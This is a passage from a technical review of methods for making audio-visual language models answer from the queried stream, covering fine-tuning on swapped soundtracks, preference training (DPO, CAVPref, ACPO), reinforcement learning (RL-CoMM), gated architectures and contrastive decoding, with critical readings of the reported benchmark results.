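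This doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognises sounds better. Before the fine-tuning, it already extracted information from soundtracks that it didn't use when asked about the sound. It also has to learn the answer classes, since even a model that recognises a truck's engine still has to learn that the option covering it is "vehicle".

The drop from aligned to misaligned clips is a better measure of resistance to conflict. It shrank from 21.4 to 8.4 points on sound questions and from 18.0 to 0.3 on picture questions. The soundtrack had almost stopped interfering with answers about the picture, but a conflicting picture still caused some errors about the sound.

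The rough calculation used earlier for untuned models can separate the two improvements. If the model answers each sound question from one stream only, the share of answers taken from the picture fell from 28% to 9%, and accuracy when using the soundtrack rose from 35% to 88%. The rise in soundtrack accuracy alone would have raised accuracy on misaligned clips from 25% to about 63%. The fall in reliance on the picture alone would have raised it to about 32%. Most of the gain would then come from better classification of sounds, and some from less reliance on the picture.

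### The missing control

One could separate these effects by fine-tuning the same model on aligned clips only, with the same questions, classes and number of training steps. Any further gain from the swapped clips would then be due to the conflict between sound and video. Chen and colleagues report no such run in either version of their paper.

In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) use a similar control on a different task. They took pairs of MUSIC-AVQA recordings that share a question, such as whether a cello can be heard, but have different answers. Pairing each picture with each soundtrack gives four clips, and each clip takes its answer from the recording that supplied the stream the question is about. For a question about sound, each picture therefore appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the picture alone can't predict the answer.

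The same four clips can measure what a model relies on. For each clip, the researchers calculated the margin between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. They then averaged the change in this margin when the soundtrack was swapped, E_A, and when the picture was swapped, E_V. Their Shortcut Index for a sound question is

SI = |E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|)

The index is 0 if the picture has no effect on the answer and 0.5 if picture and sound have equal effects. It averaged 0.559 in the starting model, a previously fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni, so the picture affected answers about the sound slightly more than the sound did. Training on the four-clip sets reduced it to 0.224 on held-out questions. When the model wrote its own answers to conflicting clips, it followed the audio 13.7 percentage points more often.

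Training on the original clips alone achieved about a third of the full method's reduction in the index and didn't make the model follow the audio more often. Another control hid a stream instead of replacing it, and another kept the swapped clips but taught the model to report a mismatch. Both left the index about twice as high as the full method did. The method seems to need both the conflict between streams and labels that follow the queried stream.

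These results also show that a model can learn to choose a stream without improving at the task overall. In a LoRA version of the experiment, the share of conflicting clips on which the model followed the audio rose from 43.1% to 60.8% during development, while accuracy on matching clips fell from 61.5% to 60.0%.

This supports the view that the swapped soundtracks themselves contributed something to the tuned model in MMA-Bench. It doesn't show how much, because Ma and Lin's model chose between two answers rather than among 49, and their loss directly rewarded the gap between those two. Measuring how much of the 54.6 points came from the swaps still requires a run trained only on aligned AudioSet clips.

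### Classes and models outside the experiment

To check whether the model had merely memorised sounds, Chen and colleagues trained another version on 29 of the 58 classes and tested it on both halves. On misaligned clips, accuracy on sound questions rose from 24.6% to 55.1% for the untrained classes and from 27.4% to 53.1% for the trained ones. The gain was at least as large for the untrained classes, which is good evidence that the model learned more than a set of particular sounds.

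A contradictory picture still lowered the model's accuracy on those new classes by 21.3 points, from 76.4% on aligned clips. Before training, the drop was 37.2 points. All the test questions had the same form as the training questions, so familiarity with that form could account for part of the gain.

Oddly, after fine-tuning, the model was right about the sound for 53.1% of misaligned clips from the trained classes but only 43.2% of aligned ones, although the picture in an aligned clip supports the right answer. A model that had learned to avoid the visible class could produce this pattern, but the results for new classes don't show it. The untuned model's scores are also hard to reconcile with the main results. On picture questions about aligned clips, it scored 76.3% and 72.3% on the two halves, which can't average to the 76.68% reported for the whole benchmark. The split test may have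 used a different selection of clips, or the table may contain an error.

Chen and colleagues presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in the Findings track in June 2026. The published version adds a second model, VideoLLaMA 2, of which they trained only the projections and self-attention layers. Its accuracy on sound questions rose from 36.12% to 95.54% for aligned clips and from 18.46% to 81.82% for misaligned ones.

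The method evidently works on more than one model. But on sound questions, VideoLLaMA 2's aligned-to-misaligned drop shrank only from 17.7 to 13.7 points, so learning the task probably accounts for an even larger part of its gain. On picture questions, the drop shrank from 20.2 to 2.3 points. After training, a wrong soundtrack barely affected either model's answers about the picture, but a wrong picture kept some of its influence on answers about the sound.

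### Choosing a stream and noticing a mismatch

The researchers also tested the tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench, without training it on that benchmark. Accuracy rose from 71.67% to 79.86% on questions about whether a visible object is making a sound, and from 80.65% to 85.32% on questions about whether something audible is visible. These are yes-or-no questions about unfamiliar clips, so the tuning helped with more than choosing from a long list of classes.

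The first gain may have little to do with learning to ignore a misleading picture, because the picture barely misled the model that Selvakumar and colleagues checked on those questions. Ma and Lin also reported a gain on this task, and most of it came from audible objects that the starting model had missed. In those cases the picture and sound agree. Separate scores for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no" would show whether the eight-point gain here came mostly from the same source.

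On the matching task, which asks whether the picture and sound belong together, accuracy was 49.57% both before and after tuning. Identical scores would be a coincidence if many answers had changed. The model may have given the same answer to almost every question in both runs, though the published scores don't show this.

The training may explain the lack of progress. Half of the training clips contained a mismatch, but no question asked about it, and the model could answer every question from one stream. Training a model to keep the other stream out of its answers might even make it worse at comparing the two, which requires using both.

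Other attempts have had a similar result. Ye and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench's two hallucination tasks with a form of reinforcement learning, but found its performance on matching disappointing. Sudheer and colleagues trained three versions of VideoLLaMA 2, and none exceeded the original model's score of 51.7% on matching.

The two skills aren't completely independent, though. Ma and Lin's training raised accuracy on the same matching task by 7.2 points, although none of their labels indicated a mismatch. This may be an indirect benefit, because a model that recognises both streams better has more to compare. The safest conclusion is that a model can learn to choose a stream without learning to detect a mismatch.

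Training on the comparison itself seems more promising for mismatch detection. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) describes experiments that train Qwen3-Omni-30B on soundtracks that are shifted in time, muted or swapped, combined in different proportions with general video data. The experiments also include four benchmarks of general video and audio-visual understanding, to check whether this training harms other abilities. The only comparable check Chen and colleagues report is AVHBench's captioning task, where the score barely changed.

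#### Two matching tests in the published paper

Results in the CVPR version seem to contradict the flat AVHBench score. In one test, the researchers shifted the soundtrack five seconds earlier or later and asked the model whether the audio and video matched. Accuracy rose from 30.8% to 60.9% after training. In another, they replaced a sound with a similar one from a different video, such as one person's clapping with someone else's, and accuracy rose from 36.7% to 52.9%.

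If "no" is always the correct answer in these tests, a stronger bias towards "no" would raise both scores without improving the result on AVHBench's balanced matching task. The untuned scores, well below 50%, are consistent with a model that usually answered "yes". The paper doesn't report results for unaltered clips alongside these figures, so it's unclear whether the tuned model can detect a five-second lag or just answers "no" more often. The correct answer to the clapping example is also debatable, since the picture and the sound come from the same kind of event.

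### When a stream is missing

The tuned model abstained on 90.27% of picture questions when the frames were black and "None of the above" was an option, up from 10.94% before tuning. It never abstained on sound questions when the soundtrack was silent, down from 9.86% before tuning.

The result for black frames suggests that the model no longer answers questions about the picture from the sound. Without the extra option, it named the original class for 8.51% of clips, down from 45.28%. This drop is desirable if the model is meant to use only the requested evidence.

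Chen and colleagues attribute the failure on silence to visual dominance, meaning that the model still sees a dog, for example, and so answers with barking. Their own figures don't fit this explanation. When the soundtrack was silent, the tuned model recognised 95.30% of the pictures, so if it had inferred the sound from the picture, it would have named the original class about that often. It did so for only 16.17% of the clips. In most cases, it must have named a sound that it could neither hear nor infer from the visible object.

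More plausibly, the tuning taught the model to map any soundtrack to one of the classes. Every training clip contained a sound, and the correct answer was always a class, so the model may label a silent clip with the class that sounds closest to silence. A list of the classes chosen for silent clips would help to test this. If one or two quiet classes made up most of the answers, the model probably wasn't choosing them from the picture.

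It is unclear why the same training produced abstention for black frames. The researchers don't report how often the tuned model chooses "None of the above" for intact clips, which would show whether it has also started to reject pictures it should recognise. Two columns of the abstention table are unusable because they are headed as results for a missing stream in the standard test but contain the scores for misaligned clips. The published version repeats the mistake.

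The model's failure on muted clips is serious for a service that describes sounds to deaf viewers. Before tuning, the model often described a sound that wasn't there but at least fitted the picture. After tuning, it still described sounds that weren't there, and they usually didn't match the original recording either.

### When the prompt changes

Some of the largest losses come from changing the text, with the recording left intact. The table compares accuracy on aligned clips.

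| Prompt | Picture question, before | Picture question, after | Sound question, before | Sound question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.68% | 94.68% | 46.60% | 88.14% |
| With a false caption | 37.81% | 91.88% | 11.98% | 28.63% |
| With 10,000 random tokens | 63.65% | 78.02% | 34.75% | 28.36% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 66.18% | 94.71% | 45.14% | 58.46% |

The best evidence that the training has a broader benefit comes from the tests with false captions. The tuned model had never trained on misleading text, yet a false caption lowered its accuracy on picture questions by only 2.8 points, compared with 38.9 points before tuning. Chen and colleagues describe this as emergent robustness that comes from aligning picture and sound.

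For sound questions, that description is misleading. Accuracy with a false caption rose from 11.98% to 28.63%, but the tuned model started from a much higher accuracy. The false caption lowered its accuracy by 59.5 points, compared with 34.6 before tuning. Random text lowered it by 59.8 points, up from 11.9, leaving the tuned model slightly less accurate than the untuned model given random text.

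After tuning, the false caption and the random tokens hurt performance on sound questions almost equally, which they had not done before. The meaning of the added text may therefore no longer be the main problem. The model learned most of its ability to name sounds from one fixed prompt, and that ability may depend on the prompt staying unchanged. It already recognized pictures well before tuning, so its picture recognition may be less sensitive to such changes. Training with varied wording and some irrelevant text would test this explanation.

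Reasoning step by step also lowered the tuned model's accuracy on sound questions about misaligned clips, from 79.79% to 55.14%, but hardly changed its accuracy on picture questions. The researchers suspect that the model describes the picture while reasoning and that this description then overrides the sound.

If that were the main cause, accuracy on aligned clips should have fallen little, because describing the picture would lead to the right answer. But it fell even further, by 29.7 points. The gap between aligned and misaligned clips was 3.3 points with step-by-step reasoning and 8.4 without it. The picture therefore doesn't seem to have gained influence. As with the added text, the model may have lost part of a skill it had learned for immediate, one-word answers. The untuned model lost only 1.5 points on aligned clips and gained 6 on misaligned ones.

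Further tests in the CVPR version fit this explanation. When the model named the sound in its own words instead of choosing from a list, accuracy rose from 3.77% to 18.5%, still far below its results with the list. When it described what it heard, its score stayed at about 32%. With several sounds played over one video, it classified the sound correctly 20.1% of the time, up from 3.2%, though the paper doesn't explain which of the sounds counts as correct. A high score on clips with one dominant sound is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do on ordinary recordings, which often contain overlapping sounds.

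### Attention after tuning

The fine-tuning made the model's attention depend more on the question. In misaligned clips, the attention shift for visual tokens rose from a maximum Cohen's d of 0.6 to 1.6, with the greatest increase in the deeper layers. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model improved by redirecting its attention in a principled way rather than by memorising.

The change in attention fits what the training rewards, and the LoRA matrices acted directly on the attention layers. But this doesn't show that the new attention pattern produced the better answers, since attention sinks also receive large weights. A stronger test would be to block the redirected attention and measure the loss in accuracy.

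The results for VideoLLaMA 2 also weaken the researchers' prediction that models with a larger attention shift before training would adapt better. VideoLLaMA 2 had almost no additional shift under conflict at the start, yet after tuning it correctly answered slightly more sound questions about misaligned clips than Qwen2.5-Omni did. Its attention shift also increased, so a model can apparently learn to shift its attention under conflict even if it barely did so before training.

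### Clips chosen with the help of the same model

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and also used it to screen the test clips. It is unclear whether they used it to screen the training clips too. The paper describes the same automatic filtering for both sets, but the project page says the model did not check the training clips.

The paper's account fits the numbers better. After the researchers simplified the classes, the smaller, balanced training part of AudioSet had 3,892 clips, of which 1,207 (31%) became training clips. In the evaluation part, Qwen2.5-Omni passed 1,102 of 3,518 clips, also 31%. If the model did screen the training clips, it learned mainly from examples whose sound and subject it could already confirm, so there is no evidence that the method would help with sounds it initially fails to detect.

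According to the project page, nobody checked the training clips by hand. In the test set, human annotators rejected 40% of the clips that the model had passed. A similar share of the training clips may be flawed in the same way, so the labels for some swapped clips are probably incomplete.

The screening also affects the comparison with larger models. The tuned model did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-30B on misaligned sound questions, and Chen and colleagues conclude that targeted training is more effective than a larger model. But only their model had been trained on these classes and questions, and its untuned version had helped to select the test clips. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni-30B on the same examples would show how much size contributes once both models have been trained on the task.

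## How do preference training, reinforcement learning and changes at answer time compare?

Fine-tuning on swapped soundtracks gives a model one correct answer for each clip. Preference training adds a wrong answer to avoid, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. Decoding methods change how the model chooses each word without changing its weights. In two of the studies that compared several kinds of training on one model, methods that contrast a recording with an altered version of itself performed best. Nobody has compared all these methods on the same model and test, so the evidence doesn't support an overall ranking.

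### Comparing answers, then comparing recordings

The standard form of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example has an input c (the recording and the question), a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as a reference, and the loss is

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|c)/p_ref(y⁺|c) − log p(y⁻|c)/p_ref(y⁻|c) ] )

Here p is the probability from the model being trained, p_ref is the probability from the frozen copy, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in probability. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "dog" and halves that of "church bell", the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1.

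Both answers in a DPO pair belong to the same recording. On an ordinary clip of a barking dog, a model can therefore learn to prefer "barking" to "ringing" from the picture alone. Chowdhury and colleagues designed CAVPref to close this loophole, by adding comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the recording changes. For sound, training increases

log σ( β log p(y⁺|V, A⁺, q)/p_ref(y⁺|V, A⁺, q) − β log p(y⁺|V, A⁻, q)/p_ref(y⁺|V, A⁻, q) )

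where V is the video, q the question, A⁺ the right soundtrack and A⁻ a wrong or missing one. The picture and the text are the same on both sides, so only the soundtrack can make the difference. A matching term compares right and wrong video. CAVPref also varies β between 0.1 and 1, with low values for pairs that differ little.

The table shows VideoLLaMA 2's accuracy on five of AVTrustBench's nine tasks, before training and after each method. Supervised fine-tuning here means ordinary training on correct answers.

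| Fault the model should notice | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | CAVPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture | 26.27% | 35.27% | 36.53% | 54.83% |
| Wrong soundtrack | 23.83% | 31.18% | 32.16% | 53.57% |
| Missing picture | 47.64% | 52.92% | 53.86% | 69.81% |
| Missing soundtrack | 43.80% | 48.52% | 49.91% | 69.12% |
| Correct option missing from the list | 20.38% | 25.68% | 35.82% | 41.45% |

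DPO helped most when the fault was in the answer options, and hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning when the fault was in the recording. The researchers used the new comparisons between recordings for only five of the nine tasks. A version of CAVPref without its last component, described below, was 10.2 to 14.9 points more accurate than DPO on those five tasks and less than one point more accurate on the other four. This is good evidence that the gain came from comparing recordings, and not just from longer training or better pairs.

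The last component is meant to protect rare categories by minimising the worst-case loss over mixtures of examples similar to the training set. The published formula, −λ log E[exp(L/λ)] with L = log σ(…), has the opposite effect. If λ = 1 and σ is 0.9 for one pair and 0.3 for another, the easy pair gets three-quarters of the weight in training and the hard pair a quarter, whereas ordinary DPO weights them equally. This could help by discounting mislabelled pairs, but it wouldn't favour rare or difficult ones. The component added another 2.1 to 7.1 points for VideoLLaMA 2, though the reason is unclear.

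The "30.19%" in the paper's abstract is a percentage-point gain for another model, video-SALMONN, whose accuracy on clips with the wrong soundtrack rose from 24.58% to 54.77%. The comparison of methods covers only the nine tasks, and in most of them the right response is to reject the options or the recording. A model that chose "None of the above" too readily would also do well on these tasks, so interpreting the results requires a matching score for intact clips.

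### Swapped soundtracks as preference pairs

Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, used the same idea to make models answer from the sound. Their method, ACPO, uses two kinds of training pair. In the first, the bell clip has a barking soundtrack and the model is asked what it hears. The preferred answer describes the barking, and the rejected one describes the bell tower. The second kind trains the model to give a caption about a ringing bell a higher probability with the original soundtrack than with the barking.

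One comparison tested four kinds of training on VideoLLaMA 2, using AVHBench's questions about whether a visible object is making a sound. Accuracy was 74.0% before training, 76.2% after supervised fine-tuning on correct captions, 76.0% after DPO on unaltered clips, 78.4% after OmniDPO and 79.9% after ACPO. DPO on unaltered clips was therefore no better than supervised fine-tuning. *OmniDPO* (2025) adds noise to the picture or the sound to create the inferior recording.

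Baid and colleagues argue that noise is too weak a contrast, because a noisy recording of a bell still broadly matches a picture of one. The 1.5-point difference is a poor test of that argument, because around 40% of ACPO's training examples were the same kinds of pair that OmniDPO uses. The comparison is therefore between noise alone and a mixture of noise and swaps.

Part of ACPO's gain came from answering "yes" less often. The correct answers to these AVHBench questions are split evenly between "yes" and "no", so the published precision and recall imply that accuracy rose from about 60% to 77% on "no" questions and fell from 88.5% to 82.8% on "yes" questions. The gain on "no" questions is about three times the loss on "yes" questions, which a shift towards "no" alone wouldn't usually produce.

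ACPO also improved descriptions of sound in general. On clips with swapped soundtracks, the CIDEr score for wording rose from 13.1 to 30.6, and on matched clips it rose almost as much, from 27.9 to 43.6. As with the tuning on swapped soundtracks, much of the benefit seems to come from describing sounds better, whether or not they match the picture. Training only on the second kind of pair made the model rely too heavily on the audio and left it less accurate about the picture than before training.

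#### Pairs that teach a model to report a mismatch

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* instead uses altered soundtracks to create pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers took home videos of accidents, such as falls and skiing crashes, in which the picture strongly suggests a particular sound, and shifted, muted or swapped the soundtrack. The preferred answer reports that the thud comes too late, that the clip is silent or that the sound doesn't fit, while the rejected answer describes the sound the picture suggests.

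Before any training, the tested models rarely detected these edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the edit in 13.4% of muted clips and 18.3% of swapped ones. Qwen3-Omni-30B, which the researchers later trained, detected it in none of the muted clips and classified 98% of the shifted ones as synchronised.

Training began with a supervised warm-up on altered clips, followed by DPO on 10,000 examples, a mix of pairs about timing and pairs about general video. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two tests of timing and two of ordinary video understanding.

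| Training of Qwen3-Omni-30B | Timing, the researchers' test | Timing, VGGSoundSync | Video-MME | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 36.8 | 69.2 | 49.1 |
| Supervised warm-up only | 73.9 | – | – | – |
| Supervised training on the final mixture | 76.1 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| Warm-up, then DPO with the model's own wrong answers | 75.4 | 55.7 | 69.3 | 50.9 |
| Warm-up, then DPO on the final mixture | 83.1 | 56.4 | 70.1 | 52.1 |

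The first score, 34.3%, is about what a model would get by always answering "synchronised" if a third of the clips were in sync. The supervised warm-up accounts for roughly four-fifths of the improvement on that test. DPO's contribution seems to have been protecting other abilities. Supervised training on the mixture lowered the model's Video-MME score by 25 points, while the DPO versions lost nothing. The researchers conclude that preference training is the key to avoiding this damage. That is plausible, but they don't report the warmed-up model's Video-MME score, and the two recipes differ in more than the loss function.

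On VGGSoundSync, whose clips come from a different source, the final mixture was only 0.7 points better than DPO with the model's own wrong answers. The more elaborate preference pairs helped mainly on clips like the researchers' own.

Training on timing barely improved the detection of muted and swapped soundtracks, so learning to detect late sound evidently doesn't teach a model to detect missing sound. To fix this, the researchers added a small amount of supervised training on muting and swapping. The average gain across all three kinds of edit reached the 28 points given in the abstract only after this addition.

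### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-Omni-3B consider the sound separately from the picture. Their method, RL-CoMM, has the model write what it hears, then what it sees, then its answer. It builds on a standard technique, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each question, and a formula gives each one a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

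In plain GRPO, the reward depends on the right format and the right answer. RL-CoMM changes this to three parts:

- One point for the correct format.
- One point if the final answer is right and the account of the sound closely matches an account by a second model. This second model receives only the audio and the correct answer, so the picture can't mislead it.
- A coherence score for how well the accounts of sound and picture fit together, plus one point if the final answer is right.

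Suppose three responses have the correct format and a coherence score of 0.7. The first answers correctly and describes the sound well, and receives a reward of 3.7. The second answers correctly but describes the wrong sound, and receives 2.7. The third answers incorrectly and receives 1.7. Their advantages are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, so in this group training does not reinforce the second response, even though its answer is correct.

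The coherence score is a questionable choice for conflicting streams. In the bell-and-dog clip, an accurate account would mention barking and a bell, but a response that invented ringing would be more coherent because those two details don't fit together. The model trained on ordinary clips, where coherence is usually a good sign, but the reward doesn't encourage it to report that two streams disagree.

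A final stage trains the model on correct answers, without reinforcement learning, and makes it more certain of them. On audio-visual questions from MUSIC-AVQA, accuracy was 70.05% with plain GRPO, 74.49% with the stepwise rewards and 79.46% with the final stage added. The final stage accounted for more than half of the gain over plain GRPO.

#### The results on muted instruments

Ye and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model initially scored 8.22% on AV-ConfuseBench's 73 questions about a muted instrument. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by 2.74 percentage points, while GRPO raised it by 6.85 points and RL-CoMM by 19.18 points.

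| Training of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Correct answers out of 73 | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8.22% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 5.48% | −2.74 |
| GRPO | 11 | 15.07% | +6.85 |
| RL-CoMM | 20 | 27.40% | +19.18 |

The loss from supervised fine-tuning is two questions and could easily be chance. RL-CoMM's gain of 14 questions is more substantial, but the model still answered that the muted instrument was audible nearly three times out of four, which is worse than random guessing. Some of the gain may also reflect a greater tendency to answer "no", which is always correct on this test.

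On AVHBench, accuracy rose from 59.65% to 65.63% on questions about whether a visible object is making a sound, and from 65.85% to 78.96% on whether an audible object is visible. On matching, it rose only from 48.77% to 51.85%. For the first two groups, accuracy is 8 to 13 points lower than the reported precision and F1 scores imply for a balanced test, possibly because some replies were neither "yes" nor "no". If so, part of the gain could come from learning the answer format.

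Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA's ordinary audio-visual questions from 54.95% to 70.41%, slightly more than GRPO did, but left the model no better at noticing a muted instrument. A model can evidently learn a dataset without learning to check the sound, so which method comes out ahead depends on which of the two is tested.

### When alignment changes only the bias

Sudheer and colleagues report results that seem to contradict these successes. They trained three versions of VideoLLaMA 2, each meant to link audio and video more closely than the last. Accuracy on AVHBench's yes-or-no questions stayed between 49.0% and 50.2%, while the share of "yes" answers fell from 56% to 35%.

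This lack of progress is weak evidence that training can't help. Sudheer and colleagues compare their three scores, which cover all three groups of questions, with the original model's 51.7%, which covers only the matching questions. Baid and colleagues measured the original VideoLLaMA 2 at 74.0% and 77.2% on the other two groups. Combined, these figures give the original model an overall accuracy of about 67%.

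If the two sets of measurements are comparable, the new training failed to teach the model to compare streams and also destroyed most of its ability to say what was visible or audible. The researchers trained new projections for picture and sound along with the LoRA matrices, and projections that don't yet fit the language model could have this effect. ACPO improved the same model by adjusting only its existing audio projection. The two studies' results may therefore differ more because of how much of the model the training disturbed than because of the value of alignment.

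### Training directly on mismatch detection

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions of the kind used in AVHBench, and even this simple training made it less prone to hallucinate across modalities. The result is a best case, because the training and the test share a small set of question forms. It still shows that models can learn the task when trained on it directly, whereas matching scores moved little in studies that trained models on something else.

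*AVID* (2026) extends this approach to long videos. Its 11,200 videos last almost four minutes on average and contain 39,400 inserted conflicts in eight categories. A program sorts each segment by whether it shows someone speaking, has a voice-over or is mainly scenery, then selects a conflict that suits it. The model must detect a conflict, identify when it occurs, classify it and explain it.

The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on this task. It scored 36.1% at locating conflicts, compared with 26.2% for the best of the other models. The score is the time shared by the predicted and true intervals, divided by the total time they cover. If a conflict lasts from second 14 to second 24 and the model predicts seconds 10 to 20, the intervals share 6 seconds out of 14, which scores 43%. An average of 36.1% is therefore still rather imprecise.

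Its explanations scored 2.8 times as high as the untuned model's on BLEU-4, which counts sequences of four words shared with a reference text. Fine-tuning teaches a model the reference style as well as the task, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much the reasoning improved. The tuned model also trained on conflicts made by the same process as the test conflicts, so it may partly be detecting traces of editing. A test on naturally occurring conflicts would be more convincing.

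### Weighting the streams by the question

Another approach changes the architecture. Ding, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Modalities Are Equal*, describe UniMVU, which adds a layer between the encoders and the language model. Like QuART in RAVEN, the layer uses the question to weigh the recording. It gives each stream a weight β, based on how strongly the question's tokens attend to a summary of that stream, and gives each token within the stream a weight w. The β values add up to one across streams and the w values add up to one within a stream. If O is a token's vector after attention, the layer replaces it with

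O + βwO = (1 + βw)O

A question about loudness should increase β for the sound, and a question about colour should increase it for the picture. But the effect is small. If a soundtrack has 100 tokens and a β of 0.8, the average token's vector grows by 0.8%. The factor is never less than one, so the gates can strengthen relevant evidence but can't switch off a misleading stream. Ding and colleagues chose this design so that an early mistake about relevance wouldn't discard evidence.

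The published tests use ordinary questions. With a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, simply joining the picture and sound tokens gave 77.5% accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA. An extra attention layer raised it to 78.8%, the token weights to 80.4% and the stream weights to 81.9%. A larger language model benefited less. At 7 billion parameters, UniMVU scored 83.7%, compared with 81.9% for PAVE, a similar system without gates. The advantage disappeared when one 7-billion-parameter model had to handle all of the paper's tasks, including questions about 3D scenes, and scored 81.6%.

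These gains show that weighing streams by the question helps when the streams agree, but not that UniMVU would answer "dog" when the picture shows a bell. Its training examples are ordinary recordings, in which attending to the irrelevant stream rarely leads to a wrong answer, so they do little to teach the model to keep the streams strictly separate.

### Changing how the model answers

Decoding methods need no training data at all. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once on the full recording and once with part of the input masked, and favours words whose scores depend on the masked part. In a simple version, the adjusted score of each word is

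(1 + α) × score with everything − α × score with the sound masked

Suppose "church bell" scores 4 in both runs, while "dog" scores 3 with the sound and 0 without it. The unadjusted model answers "church bell". With α = 1, "church bell" stays at 4 and "dog" rises to 6, so the answer changes to "dog".

Audio-visual contrastive decoding (AVCD) applies this principle to models that receive both picture and sound. Baid and colleagues point out that it adds computation to every answer and doesn't improve the model's internal representation of the sound. If the model mistakes the bark for a car horn, the adjustment makes "car horn" a more likely answer. The method therefore helps when a model recognises the sound but answers from the picture, and does little when the model can't recognise the sound.

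Fork-Merge Decoding instead sends the picture and the sound through the early layers separately, then merges their hidden states for the remaining layers. This prevents the picture from altering the audio tokens at the start. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that picture and sound influence each other mainly in the early and middle layers, which gives the idea some support. After the merge, though, the later layers still have to resolve the conflict between the two inputs.

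Giving the model fewer video frames can also help. On AVHBench's questions about whether a visible object is making a sound, VideoLLaMA 2 answered 76.8% correctly with few frames and 74.0% with more. That 2.8-point gain is nearly half of ACPO's 5.9 points and required no training. But when Baid and colleagues removed the sound from questions about whether something audible is visible, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 61.5%, so always removing one stream would reduce accuracy on some questions.

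Stronger interventions at answer time can also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues raised the scores of the options that reject a false premise.

### Costs, aims and the limits of comparison

The methods differ in when they need extra computation. Preference training happens once, and the model then answers as quickly as before. Training with ACPO took about three hours on one graphics processor with 5,000 pairs, while training the smaller version of UniMVU across all datasets took 80 hours on two processors. Reinforcement learning takes more computation per example because the model has to write several responses to each question, and RL-CoMM also writes out its reasoning every time it answers. Contrastive decoding needs no training but runs the model at least one extra time for each answer.

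| Method | Training data | Extra work per answer | Effect on ordinary tasks | Kind of answer it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVPref | Preference pairs from AVTrustBench | None | No score in the main comparison | Rejecting faulty input or options |
| ACPO | 5,000 pairs | None | No change in understanding audio alone; slightly poorer wording about the picture | Following the queried stream |
| DPO on timing | 10,000 examples after a warm-up | None | Video-MME up 0.9 points | Reporting a mismatch |
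| RL-CoMM | 100 warm-up examples and about a fifth of the usual training set | Written reasoning | MUSIC-AVQA up 24.5 points, after training on it | Following the queried stream |
| UniMVU | Each task's usual training set | One small extra layer | MUSIC-AVQA up 1.8 to 4.6 points over PAVE | Answering ordinary questions |
| AVCD | None | At least one extra run | – | Using evidence the model has neglected |

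A method that needs few training examples can still need a lot of preparation to make them. For ACPO's pairs, a large language model has to split each caption into what is visible and what is audible. The timing pairs need exact times for each event, which Gemini proposed and other models and people checked. Swapping soundtracks between labelled clips, as Chen and colleagues did, needs less preparation, but it only produces questions whose answer is a class.

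Results from different papers aren't comparable, even on the same questions. On AVHBench's questions about whether a visible object is making a sound, Qwen2.5-Omni started at 59.65% in the RL-CoMM study, 66.7% in the ACPO study and 71.67% in the study of swapped soundtracks. The RL-CoMM study used the 3-billion-parameter version and the swapped-soundtrack study used the 7-billion-parameter one, and the studies may also differ in their prompts and how they handled malformed replies. Scores rose by 6.0, 2.6 and 8.2 points respectively. The differences between these gains are smaller than the spread in starting scores, so they aren't a reason to prefer one method to another.

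Comparisons within a paper are fairer than comparisons between papers, but in every case the researchers' own method won, and they had more reason to tune it than its rivals. The papers also measure different things. CAVPref's 53.57% is for rejecting a clip with the wrong soundtrack, whereas ACPO is meant to make a model describe that soundtrack correctly without objecting to it. A model that met one study's goal could therefore fail the other's test.
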